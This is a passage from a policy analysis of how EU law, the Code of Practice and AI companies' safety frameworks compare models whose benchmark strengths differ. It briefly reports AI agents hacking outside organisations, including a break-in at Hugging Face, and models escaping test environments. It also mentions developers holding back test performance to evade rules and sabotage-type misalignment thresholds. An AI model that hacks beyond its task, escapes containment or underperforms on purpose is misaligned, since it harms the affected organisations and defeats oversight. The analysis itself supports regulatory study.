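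Comparing capabilities therefore matters most when a developer contests the presumption or the Commission considers a designation. Both the Act and the Code's chairs refer to the most advanced models in the plural. The chairs' statement on the website EU Artificial Intelligence Act gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples. With several models at the top, "match or exceed" could mean several things.

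### Five readings of "match or exceed"

Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) published scores that we can use to compare these readings in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*. They wrote it for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, but it does not represent the Commission's position. They ran 33 models on four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond, the hardest level of MATH, and HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. The table shows their top eleven models, with an index explained below.

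| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA Diamond | MATH level 5 | HumanEval | Index | Compared with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 79.2% | 66.2% | 95.2% | 97.0% | 3.11 | dominates |
| o1-preview | 81.3% | 71.7% | 73.0% | 95.1% | 2.79 | dominates |
| o1-mini | 73.9% | 59.6% | 88.0% | 93.9% | 2.53 | dominates |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 76.3% | 61.1% | 71.5% | 86.0% | 2.10 | incomparable |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 76.3% | 55.1% | 66.2% | 88.4% | 1.83 | incomparable |
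| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 77.5% | 56.1% | 56.6% | 93.9% | 1.78 | dominates |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.4% | 53.5% | 61.4% | 82.3% | 1.34 | incomparable |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 71.4% | 44.9% | 60.3% | 82.3% | 1.11 | incomparable |
| GPT-4o | 73.5% | 43.9% | 47.6% | 90.2% | 0.99 | – |
| Mistral Large | 69.7% | 41.9% | 55.6% | 86.6% | 0.94 | incomparable |
| GPT-4o mini | 63.2% | 44.4% | 52.1% | 87.8% | 0.80 | incomparable |

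These models date from February 2025 or earlier and are far behind today's best. The table is useful for comparing rules, but not for deciding which current models the Act covers.

The group has no single most advanced model. o1-preview leads o3-mini on MMLU-Pro and GPQA, while o3-mini leads on mathematics and programming. No model in the group dominates either of them, and o3-mini dominates the other 31. The number of models with high-impact capabilities therefore depends on how the law is read.

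| Reading | Models covered, out of 33 |
|---|---|
| Reaches the highest score on every benchmark | 0 |
| No other model dominates it | 2 |
| Scores at least as high as GPT-4o on every benchmark | 5 |
| Reaches GPT-4o's total on the index | 9 |
| GPT-4o does not dominate it | 16 |

The first reading can't be right, because it would cover no model. OpenAI could successfully argue that o1-preview isn't covered because it trails o3-mini by 22 points in mathematics, and that o3-mini isn't covered because it trails o1-preview by 5.5 points on GPQA.

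The second reading always covers at least one model, but if one model clearly beat the rest, none of the others would have the extra duties. If a new model scored 98% on all four tests, o3-mini and o1-preview would no longer qualify, even though their capabilities hadn't changed. The second reading also leaves out o1-mini, which is better than GPT-4o at everything, because o3-mini is better still.

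A regulator could instead require a model to score at least as high on every test as one of the top models. If the chosen top model is maximal, only that model or one with identical scores can pass, so this amounts to the second reading. The rule covers more models only if the regulator uses a model below the very top as the standard, as the third reading does with GPT-4o. That reading covers GPT-4o and the four models that dominate it. It leaves out Gemini 1.5 Pro because that model is four points behind GPT-4o in programming, even though it is 17 points ahead on GPQA and 24 points ahead in mathematics.

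The last reading is the most cautious, since it covers every model that GPT-4o does not clearly beat. But it is very sensitive to bad data. It covers Llama 3 8B, one of the weakest models in the study, because that model scored 47.7% in mathematics and GPT-4o scored 47.6%. It also covers Llama 2 7B, whose recorded mathematics score of 73.3% is slightly above o1-preview's and almost certainly wrong.

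### An index with GPT-4o as the cutoff

Hobbhahn and colleagues prefer an index. They get its weights from the data, using principal components in three steps:

1. For each benchmark, subtract the average score and divide by the spread of the scores, so that all four benchmarks are on the same scale.
2. Find the first principal component, which they interpret as general capability.
3. Divide each benchmark's share in that component by its spread, which turns the shares into weights for the original scores.

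With scores written as fractions from 0 to 1, the result is

index = 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA + 2.30 × MATH + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

On the common scale, the four benchmarks count almost equally, each with 23% to 26% of the weight. In the formula, a point on GPQA counts for more than a point on HumanEval because the models' GPQA scores are closer together. The first component accounts for 69% of the variation, which means the four scores contain about two dimensions of information by Sha and Zhao's formula.

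A model has high-impact capabilities if its index is at least as high as that of a *reference model* chosen by the regulator. Hobbhahn and colleagues used GPT-4o as an example, which gives a cutoff of 0.99. The index alone doesn't determine which models are the most advanced, because the regulator must first decide which model is borderline. This decision has a large effect, since the rule would cover two models instead of nine if o1-preview were the reference. Hobbhahn and colleagues thought that OpenAI's o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 would have been a more realistic reference by July 2025.

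Because the rule is monotone, the four models that dominate GPT-4o are above the cutoff under any positive weights. For the other models, the Foster, McGillivray and Seth test used earlier for the HDI gives the share of the weights that a critic would have to replace to make a model score the same as GPT-4o.

| Model | Position relative to the cutoff | Share of weights to replace |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | above | 82% |
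| Gemini 1.5 Pro | above | 72% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | above | 30% |
| GPT-4o mini | below | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | above | 12% |
| Mistral Large | below | 6% |

Mistral Large is the closest case. It trails GPT-4o by two to four points on three tests and leads by eight in mathematics. The two models tie when the weight on mathematics rises from 2.30 to about 2.94, or from 23% to 27% of the total weight, and Mistral Large leads at any higher weight. Iceland keeps its narrow lead over Norway in the HDI under changes more than twice as large.

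A regulator would struggle to explain to Mistral's lawyers why mathematics should get 27% of the weight rather than 23%, or the reverse. It could defend the verdict on DeepSeek-V3 much more easily, even though GPT-4o beats that model in programming.

### What the robustness tests measured

Hobbhahn and colleagues tested how much their ranking changes when the data change. They measured agreement with the original ranking by Kendall's tau.

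| Change | Kendall's tau | Pairs that change order |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise with a standard deviation of 2.5 points | 0.97 | 2% |
| Noise of 5 points | 0.91 | 4% |
| One benchmark removed | 0.91–0.93 | 3–4% |
| Two benchmarks removed | 0.80–0.88 | 6–10% |
| 20 of the 33 models removed before setting the weights | 0.98 | 1% |

They concluded that the method is robust enough for practical purposes, although they called the tests preliminary. The results support the index as a ranking of all 33 models. A plain average of the four scores also puts the same nine models at or above GPT-4o's level.

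The 33 models are mostly far apart, with indices from −4.0 to 3.1, so almost any method would rank them in a similar order. But a change of method mainly affects legal status for the few models near the cutoff. Removing any one of the four benchmarks, with the other three weights unchanged, changes the status of at least one model. Without MMLU-Pro, GPQA or HumanEval, Mistral Large moves above GPT-4o. Without MATH, Qwen2.5-72B falls below GPT-4o. Kendall's tau stays above 0.9 in all four cases because it counts a reversal at the cutoff the same as one between two models that no law would cover. A better test for a regulator would be the share of models whose legal status changes.

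The data had other problems, which Hobbhahn and colleagues acknowledge. They describe the table as a proof of concept, and they filled in a few missing scores statistically. DeepSeek-R1 came 31st because it kept running out of space before giving an answer. Such failures also affect the weights, because they widen the spread of scores on a benchmark, and the method divides each benchmark's scores by that spread.

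### Cheap tests first

Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest running the tests in stages to save money, and they give illustrative cutoffs. A model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro would not count as having high-impact capabilities and would need no more tests. The next stage would require 40% on GPQA and 45% on MATH. Only models that passed both stages would take the remaining benchmarks, which in the full proposal include two expensive tests of AI agents, one on fixing software and one on machine-learning engineering.

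The early stages work like an intersection rule, so a high score later can't make up for a low one at the start. All nine models at or above the GPT-4o cutoff would pass. But a model that scored 64% on MMLU-Pro, 72% on GPQA, 95% on MATH and 97% on HumanEval would be exempt under the first test, even though its index would be about 2.9, the second highest in the study. Such a rule suits a law about general ability better than one about particular dangers.

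The stages also make it easier for developers to avoid the rule, since they would need to hold back performance on only one test. Hobbhahn and colleagues expect poor scores to damage a developer's reputation. They would also ban training on the test questions, and let the regulator replace the developer's result with its own if it gets a substantially better one with the same methods.

They recommend revising the benchmarks and cutoff every six months, dropping any test on which the three most capable models score within one point of the maximum. As the cutoff rises, some models would lose their high-impact status. This follows from the Act's wording and would let a small regulator concentrate on the newest models. But an older model doesn't become less dangerous when a better one appears, since someone who could use it to plan an attack can still do so after the cutoff has moved.

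### No higher on any test

The second comparison comes from the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published in July 2025. Developers who sign it can treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a *safe reference model*. They make this judgement separately for each systemic risk, such as cyberattacks or chemical and biological weapons.

The reference must meet three conditions:

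- It was on the market before the Code came out, or its developer has completed the full risk assessment, found the risks acceptable and sent a report to the Commission's AI Office.
- The company making the comparison knows enough about its design, capabilities and safeguards. The Code assumes this for a company's own models. For another company's model, it requires as much information as a full assessment would need, including the model's parameters.
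- There is no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

The new model must then meet three more:

- The company foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- Its scores on relevant, up-to-date, lightweight benchmarks are "all lower than or equal to" those of the reference, apart from a negligible margin of error.
- No known difference in its design, behaviour or safeguards would materially increase the risk.

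The benchmark condition is dominance with ties allowed, so it doesn't require weighting the benchmarks or putting their scores on a common scale. Mistral's lawyers and the regulator could disagree about how much mathematics should count and still agree on whether a model passes.

The Code also gives a definite answer for crossing profiles. A model that scores higher than the reference on even one test doesn't qualify, so its developer keeps the full set of duties. The rule is also monotone, because any model that dominates a disqualified one scores above the reference on that same test and is disqualified too. Article 3(64) would be easier to apply if it also had a default for crossing profiles.

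The Code adds the other two conditions because a less capable model is not necessarily safe. A small model might refuse fewer dangerous requests than a large one, for example. Applying the whole rule takes more discretion than comparing benchmark scores, because someone must judge whether a difference in behaviour is "material".

### What a developer can skip

A model that qualifies gets four main exemptions:

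- The developer need not hire independent evaluators to test it for that risk before release.
- It need not give outside researchers free access to study that risk after release.
- If the model qualifies for every systemic risk the developer has identified, the developer can skip the six-monthly update of its report to the AI Office.
- The developer need not publish a summary of that report.

The developer still has to identify the risks, run the benchmarks and justify the comparison in its report. Campos expected the rule to save more work than this list suggests. In his example, a company releasing three versions of Anthropic's Claude (Opus, Sonnet and Haiku) at once would do most of the safety work on Opus, the largest, and very little specifically for the other two.

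If the reference model stops qualifying, for example because new evidence shows that its risks are unacceptable, the developer has six months to find another or complete everything it skipped. The Code doesn't specify what happens if the new model is dangerous during those six months, although the developer still has a general duty to keep the new model's risks acceptable.

### Small models that beat their larger relatives

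Hobbhahn and colleagues' data can show how often a smaller model would pass the benchmark condition. Their four tests measure general ability, whereas the Code requires tests relevant to each risk, so the results below are only illustrative.

| Model | Reference | Scores above the reference | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 1.5 Pro | none | yes |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | none | yes |
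| Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 405B | none | yes |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | Claude 3 Opus | none | yes |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Claude 3 Opus | MATH, by 6.5 points | no |
| GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | GPQA by 0.5, MATH by 4.5 | no |
| Nova Lite | Nova Pro | HumanEval, by 1.8 | no |
| o1-mini | o1-preview | MATH, by 15 points | no |

The rule works as Campos described for some families, but not for Claude 3, where Sonnet passes and the smaller Haiku fails. Haiku's mathematics score is twice Sonnet's, so the score may well be a testing error, and one such error is enough to lose the exemption. The o1-mini result looks like real specialisation. The model is weaker than o1-preview on the other three tests but much better at mathematics, and a regulator has good reason to want it assessed separately.

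The rule will rarely apply to models of similar ability, because one seldom dominates the other when there are many tests. It is therefore mainly useful for models that are clearly weaker than the reference, and these least need a second full assessment.

A developer can't combine several references either, because the Code compares single model versions. In the invented example from the start, system A scores 80, 60 and 50, and system B scores 65, 75 and 55. A new system that scores 70, 70 and 50 never exceeds the better of the two, but it doesn't qualify against either one because it beats A at mathematics and B at programming. That seems right if a danger requires both skills, since the new system might manage a task that neither A nor B could.

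### Margins and the choice of tests

The Code allows a developer to ignore small increases that do not materially raise the risk. It also calls for a "sufficiently wide safety margin" when measurements are uncertain. The first provision makes it easier for a model to pass and the second makes it harder, but the Code gives no figure for either. With a two-point allowance, Nova Lite would pass. If every score had to be at least two points below the reference, Llama 3.1 70B would fail, because it scores only 1.6 points below the larger Llama model on GPQA.

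Small allowances could also add up. If each new model were one point better than the last and became the next reference, the fifth new model would be five points better than the original, although each difference looked negligible. The Code limits this by requiring newer references to have completed the full assessment. Comparing every model in such a series with the original reference would be safer.

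The choice of tests matters more, because adding a benchmark can never help a model qualify but leaving one out can. GPT-4o mini fails the comparison with GPT-4o when all four tests are counted, but it would pass if OpenAI ran only MMLU-Pro and HumanEval. A company therefore has an incentive to run few tests. Tests that have become too easy are also a problem. If both models score 100%, they count as equal under the condition, even if the new one is far more capable. The Code requires benchmarks to be at least state of the art, which should exclude such tests, but the company is the first to judge whether a benchmark meets that standard. The AI Office could reduce both problems by publishing a minimum list of benchmarks for each risk.

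### "Inferior" and "more capable"

Elsewhere, the Code says a developer need not protect a model against theft if its capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model that anyone can download, since a thief would gain little from stealing it. The Code doesn't explain how to make this comparison, and here it doesn't require lower scores on every test.

The two methods disagree when GPT-4o is compared with DeepSeek-V3, whose parameters are public. DeepSeek-V3 scores 3 to 19 points higher on three of the four benchmarks, but GPT-4o scores 1.8 points higher in programming. GPT-4o is therefore inferior according to Hobbhahn and colleagues' index, but not under dominance. The purpose of the exemption favours dominance, because a model that is better than the downloadable one at something dangerous is still worth stealing.

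The same problem affects the six-monthly reports. A developer must update them for its "most capable" models, but can skip an update if it will release a "more capable" model within a month. If the new model is better at some things and worse at others, the exemption might leave the AI Office without current information about an ability in which the old model is still ahead.

### Enforcement since August 2026

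The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). The recent AI Omnibus law postponed other parts of the Act but not this one (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the Code, but Meta has not (Soares, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026). The AI Office had 34 people working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety, so it has a practical interest in rules that let it spend less time on weaker models.

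On 24 August, the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, with additional questions about models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). On 11 September, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). By mid-October, the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). It was unclear whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment.

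No public decision or guidance seems to have settled what "match or exceed" means when each model is better at some things, or how wide the Code's safety margin should be. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk (European Commission, *Article 52*). The list would show how the Commission classifies models in practice, especially if it included the reasons for borderline cases.

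Incidents like these could also affect models that had no part in them. Soares reports that two OpenAI models powered the agent that broke into Hugging Face in July. If a company had used such a model as its safe reference for cyberattacks, the incident could be a reason to consider the reference's own risks unacceptable. The company would then have six months to find a new reference or complete the missing assessments for every model that relied on it for an exemption. The Code also lists a serious incident involving a reference model as a possible reason to update the reports on models compared with it. Companies do not have to publish which references they use, so outsiders may not know which models are affected.

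## Company safety frameworks: one threshold for each danger

Under their own safety policies, AI companies mostly don't have to decide which model is more capable. The test in European law is whether a model matches the most advanced ones overall, while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each set separate thresholds for separate dangers, such as help with biological weapons. A model that crosses a threshold gets the safeguards for that danger, however good or bad it is at everything else. But these policies also contain clauses that compare whole models, which is again a problem when each model is better than the other at some things.

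### What crossing a threshold triggers

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds. Anthropic uses the names CB-1 and CB-2 in its *system cards*, the reports it publishes with new models.

| Threshold | A model crosses it if it could | Anthropic's planned response |
|---|---|---|
| Non-novel chemical or biological weapons (CB-1) | significantly help people with basic technical training make and use such weapons | Filters for dangerous requests, controls on who is exempt from them, constant searches for ways around them, security against theft |
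| Novel chemical or biological weapons (CB-2) | stand in for the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need | At least equally strong protections over a wider range of uses, advice to policymakers on detection |
| Misalignment in high-stakes settings | use its access to commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | Monitoring, and a published account of the risk |
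| Automated research | replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or dramatically speed up AI progress | Ambitious security projects, logs of all critical development work, outside review |

For each threshold, Anthropic also recommends stronger measures for the whole industry, but it does not promise to follow them if its competitors don't.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability levels, High and Critical, in each of three categories: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A High model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and it needs adequate safeguards before release. A Critical model could open new routes, and it also needs safeguards during development. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, High capability in biology or chemistry triggers security controls and, for public releases, protections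 against misuse. Only High capability in cybersecurity also triggers safeguards against the model pursuing the wrong goals.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework works similarly. The September 2025 version has "critical capability levels" for biological and similar weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and AI research. When a model reaches one, the company strengthens security and reviews the case for the model's safety before releasing it.

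### No exchange rate between dangers

The thresholds form a union rule like the one for household poverty, because crossing any one of them brings extra duties. The duties depend on which thresholds a system crosses. Suppose a company scores three systems out of 100 for each danger, with a cutoff of 70.

| System | Biology | Hacking | AI research | Average | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
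| E | 75 | 40 | 60 | 58 | biology |
| F | 50 | 80 | 60 | 63 | hacking |
| G | 65 | 65 | 65 | 65 | none |

The company doesn't need to rank E and F, which are incomparable, or decide how many points of biology are worth a point of hacking. An index with equal weights and a cutoff of 65 would cover only G, which is below all three thresholds.

A company still has to choose the cutoffs. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Either is enough, so nobody has to convert lives into dollars case by case. But OpenAI had to judge that both amounts of harm deserve the same precautions.

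### Opus 5.5, Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as above CB-1 but below CB-2, and as below the threshold for automated research. In November, Anthropic also kept Claude Mythos 5.2 below CB-2, and Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with that decision in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

OpenAI (2026) rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity in its system card, the first time it had given a model that rating. Given the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems, and ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI responded by isolating the model more strictly, encrypting saved copies of it and monitoring its tool use.

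None of these decisions required ranking the models. Even if Epoch AI's index had put Opus 5.5 ahead of Astra, Astra would still have needed its cyber safeguards and Opus 5.5 its biological ones. The ratings don't show that Opus 5.5 is worse at hacking than Astra, though, because Anthropic has no cyber threshold for it to cross.

Mowshowitz explains in *Claude Opus 5* that Anthropic's model of that name matched or beat the company's Claude Fable 5 on many evaluations but was weaker at cyberattacks and biological threats. It was weaker in these areas partly because Anthropic had avoided training it on relevant material. A developer can therefore make a model less dangerous in one area without making it less useful in most others.

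The thresholds don't fully determine the safeguards either. Anthropic treats both Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 as CB-1 models, but it gave Opus 5.5 the expanded biological safeguards it had used for Fable 5 and gave Sonnet 5.5 the same protections as Opus 5. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong cyber and biology safeguards, but organisations must apply for access to Mythos. Models with identical capabilities can need different safeguards because the risk also depends on who is using them.

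### Several moderate abilities together

Separate thresholds can miss a danger that requires several abilities at once. Suppose an attacker has to break into a laboratory's files and then understand the biology in them, and a system can help only if it scores at least 60 on both hacking and biology. E is too weak at hacking and F is too weak at biology, but G could help, even though it triggers no safeguards.

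The company can fix this without weights by also covering any system that scores at least 60 on both. The whole rule then becomes a list of minimum profiles:

| Biology | Hacking | AI research |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | any | any |
| any | 70 | any |
| any | any | 70 |
| 60 | 60 | any |

The rule covers a system that meets every minimum in at least one row. When scores are whole numbers from 0 to 100, a company can write any monotone rule as a list like this. The company can take any system that the rule covers and lower its scores one point at a time for as long as the rule still covers it. This always ends at a minimum profile, which belongs on the list. Because the rule is monotone, it also covers every profile that dominates a listed one.

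The difficulty is knowing which combinations are dangerous. Three abilities have only four combinations of two or more, but six abilities have 57.

A model crosses Anthropic's misalignment threshold only if people rely on it heavily, it has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it has at least a moderate capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge. Reliance and access depend on how people use the model, so the same model could cross the threshold inside an AI company but not in a customer's office. OpenAI has no such threshold, but it is studying long-range autonomy and the undermining of safeguards as possible future categories.

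### Many tests within one danger

Biology also involves several abilities, so even within this one domain, a model can be stronger than another in some abilities and weaker in others. Mowshowitz quotes results from the system card, including an Anthropic exercise in which participants used Mythos 5.2 to work on two scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare earths.

| Measure | Result | Suggests a model close to CB-2? |
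|---|---|---|
| Estimated time to reproduce the reports without the model | 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5 | yes |
| Participants who said they couldn't have finished in 16 hours without it | 27 of 32 | yes |
| Highest feasibility score for any report so far | 3 out of 10 | no |
| Scientific judgement | cited papers of only superficial relevance and overrated the novelty of small changes | no |

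Averaging these measures would require deciding how many points of feasibility equal one working day. Anthropic seems instead to treat some weaknesses as decisive. It noted that Opus 5.5 had not improved on several weaknesses that the company had considered "disqualifying" for CB-2 in Mythos 5.1. The framework therefore applies a union rule across dangers, but something closer to an intersection rule within this one.

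That fits the definition of CB-2, because a model that cannot identify which ideas will work doesn't replace a leading specialist. But it could understate the danger, because the threshold concerns what a well-funded team could do with the model, and such a team might be able to correct some of the model's mistakes.

Mowshowitz wanted to know what higher score would have triggered the threshold. In 2024 Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance, because fixed tests can miss new risks or be too cautious, and its most accurate tests change often. These are good reasons not to fix the tests for years, but weaker reasons not to publish a pass mark for an exercise whose results Anthropic already compares across models.

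Later decisions also rely on earlier ones. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 was below CB-2, and then argued that Opus 5.5 differed from it only modestly. Modest differences can add up, like the small increases that the EU's Code allows. Mowshowitz thought it unlikely that the latest increase had pushed Mythos 5.2 over the threshold, but doubted that this method would catch a sudden jump in advance.

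Automated research is harder to judge. In February, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it was increasingly difficult to confidently rule out that a model had reached its threshold for AI research, and that doing so required more subjective judgement than it wanted. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, provided some outside evidence by testing Opus 5.5 on five tasks over ten business days. Anthropic considered the findings consistent with its own conclusion, but METR explained that it was not trying to verify compliance with any particular threshold. Mowshowitz disagrees with Anthropic's decision on this threshold for Mythos 5.2, and the dispute depends on how much AI has sped up the company's research.

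A framework needs a default for when test results are inconclusive. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. It reached a firm conclusion on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), and released the model two days later. If a company waits for proof before adding safeguards, slow testing leaves a dangerous model less protected. Adding them as soon as the danger can't be ruled out avoids this problem, and slow testing then only creates extra work.

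### Dangers left off the list

Thresholds cover only the dangers that a company lists. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025, and Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company no longer considered mass manipulation a critical risk. OpenAI said it would address persuasion in other ways, including rules for its models' behaviour, limits on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation that September.

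Anthropic tests for manipulation and cyberattacks but has no threshold for either. A version of Opus 5.5 with reduced safety training was better than Opus 5 at running a simulated covert influence campaign, but slightly worse than Mythos 5.1. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 matched or beat Mythos 5.1 on every cyberattack evaluation in its system card. In response, the company temporarily widened its safety margin against *jailbreaks*, which are ways of getting around a model's safeguards.

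So Anthropic can apply safeguards against a danger that is not on the list. But it has not stated in advance what level of hacking ability would require safeguards, which makes its decisions harder to check. Anthropic explains in general terms that it wants the policy to stay focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, and that its usage policy and other work address other concerns.

Under a union rule, a company can add a cyber or manipulation threshold without reconsidering its biology threshold, because adding a danger never removes an existing duty. With a weighted index, adding a danger could remove a duty, since the weights of the other dangers would have to shrink.

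### "Significantly more capable" than earlier models

Anthropic publishes a report on the risks of all its released models every three to six months. Between reports, it must publish an analysis if it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than every model whose relevant risks it has publicly analysed.

If "more capable" means dominance, Anthropic could avoid this duty whenever an older model leads on even one test. If it means a higher total score, Anthropic needs to weight the tests, and "significantly" requires a scale on which the size of a gap is meaningful. The policy provides neither the weights nor the scale and leaves the decision to Anthropic's judgement. The consequences are limited, because new models get a system card anyway.

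Anthropic could avoid the problem by analysing every new model unless a model it has already analysed scores at least as high on every relevant test. This rule needs only a partial order. If the new model scores higher than each analysed model on some tests and lower on others, Anthropic would analyse it, which is the same cautious default as in the EU's Code of Practice.

An earlier version of the policy relied on a single number. From 2024, Anthropic repeated its full assessment when *effective compute*, which combines training compute with improvements in method, had grown fourfold, or when six months of improvements had been made after the main training. Like the EU's compute threshold, this measure doesn't show whether a newer model has become better at anything dangerous.

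Anthropic later promised a report on sabotage risk for every future frontier model "clearly exceeding Opus 4.5's capabilities", which makes Opus 4.5 a fixed reference model. A specialized model released soon afterwards might be hard to classify, but the comparison gets easier with time because later models tend to outperform an old reference model at almost everything.

Some of Anthropic's comparisons require only dominance. Anthropic concluded that Claude Sonnet 5 did not cross the threshold for automated research because it was less capable than Claude Mythos 5 "on every automated evaluation". If Mythos 5 is below a monotone threshold, any model that Mythos 5 dominates is also below that threshold. The argument is sound to the extent that the evaluations cover the abilities that matter.

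Anthropic judged Opus 5 "not more capable overall" than Fable 5 and gave it the same rating for risk from misalignment, very low. The overall comparison was not enough to support that rating, because Opus 5 was ahead on some evaluations and one of those leads could have mattered for sabotage. Anthropic also reported that it had found no new concerning alignment properties, and that the model's ability to act covertly did not reduce Anthropic's confidence.

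Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concluded that the model did not advance the capability frontier beyond the company's most capable model. If the frontier is the set of models that no other model dominates, a specialized model can advance it without being the most capable overall. A lower total score for Opus 4.8 would therefore not be enough to establish the claim.

### When a rival has a similar model

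OpenAI said in 2025 that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would announce any adjustment publicly. If "high-risk" means reaching a threshold in one category, a rival's biology model might justify changing OpenAI's biology safeguards but not its cyber safeguards. A comparison of overall capability would not distinguish between biology and cyber risks.

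Anthropic's commitments about competitors also depend mainly on one threshold. They concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as models that cross the threshold for automated research. If Anthropic has or is about to have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and release as needed until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. Because leading here means crossing the threshold first, Anthropic needs evidence about its rivals' unreleased models but doesn't have to decide how much each capability counts. The commitment ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a "significant lead", and judging that requires a measure of how far ahead it is, such as months.

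Comparing safeguards is harder. If every competitor with a highly capable model can make a strong case that it has contained the risk, Anthropic promises to at least match their "overall risk reduction posture". But safeguards also vary along several dimensions. One company may be better protected against theft while another monitors its models more closely. Deciding whether either has matched the other overall requires weighing one kind of protection against the other.

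A further commitment avoids this by comparing safeguards one at a time. If a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it. If it matched the best version of every safeguard, its protections would be at least as good as each rival's in every respect. But Anthropic doesn't promise to delay a model while it catches up.

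### What counts as a frontier model

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, in 2023. They defined frontier models as large-scale models that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing models and can perform a wide variety of tasks. Neither Claude Fable 5.2 nor GPT-6.2 Astra meets this definition when compared with the other, whether "exceed" means dominance or a clearly higher score on the Epoch index. A policy for frontier models should surely cover both, which is a good reason for the definition to include models that match the most advanced ones, as the EU's does.

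Another option is to include every model less than a year behind the best. This requires an index, but the distances between scores don't need to be meaningful, because the rule only compares a model with the record from a year earlier. On the Epoch index, a model released in August 2026 would have needed a score of at least 150, the record GPT-5 set in August 2025.

A version without an index would count a model as frontier unless a model more than a year old dominates it. It would cover both Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra if each beats the older models on at least one test, but it would also cover a weak model with a record on one obscure test. That might be acceptable if frontier status led only to a short evaluation, but not if it led to a full audit of the company.

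## Limits on how fast capabilities may grow

Thresholds for separate dangers do not limit how quickly a company may move from one to the next. The SAFE AI Act, a draft US bill, would let the government set such a limit. Two Democrats and a Republican outlined it on 19 November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a statement from the office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs. They released a draft text on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service.

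*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) quotes a provision that would let a federal body called CAISI require companies to set and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or limits on the resources they use to build frontier models. The provision names no benchmark, index or unit, and it seems to leave companies to specify the bounds. One company could then promise a limit in index points and another a limit in test scores, and it would be hard to tell which was stricter.

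Supporters of a slowdown have not agreed on a speed either. In July, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support work on ways to pace automated AI development. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes one signatory, Dean Ball, who wants a temporary slowdown, but to a rate still much faster than today's. Another person it quotes likes the idea of a speed limit but has "no idea" how to measure one.

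### Why a speed needs a unit

A limit on how fast capabilities may grow requires measuring how much better each new model is than the last. Ordinal scores show only which model is better. On an *interval* scale, such as temperature in Celsius, equal differences mean equal amounts everywhere, although the zero and the unit are arbitrary. That is enough for a limit in points per year. A limit in percent per year needs a *ratio* scale, which also has a true zero. Ten percent of GPT-5's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index is 15 points only because Epoch AI chose to set that score at 150. If Epoch had subtracted 100 from every score, ten percent would be 5 points.

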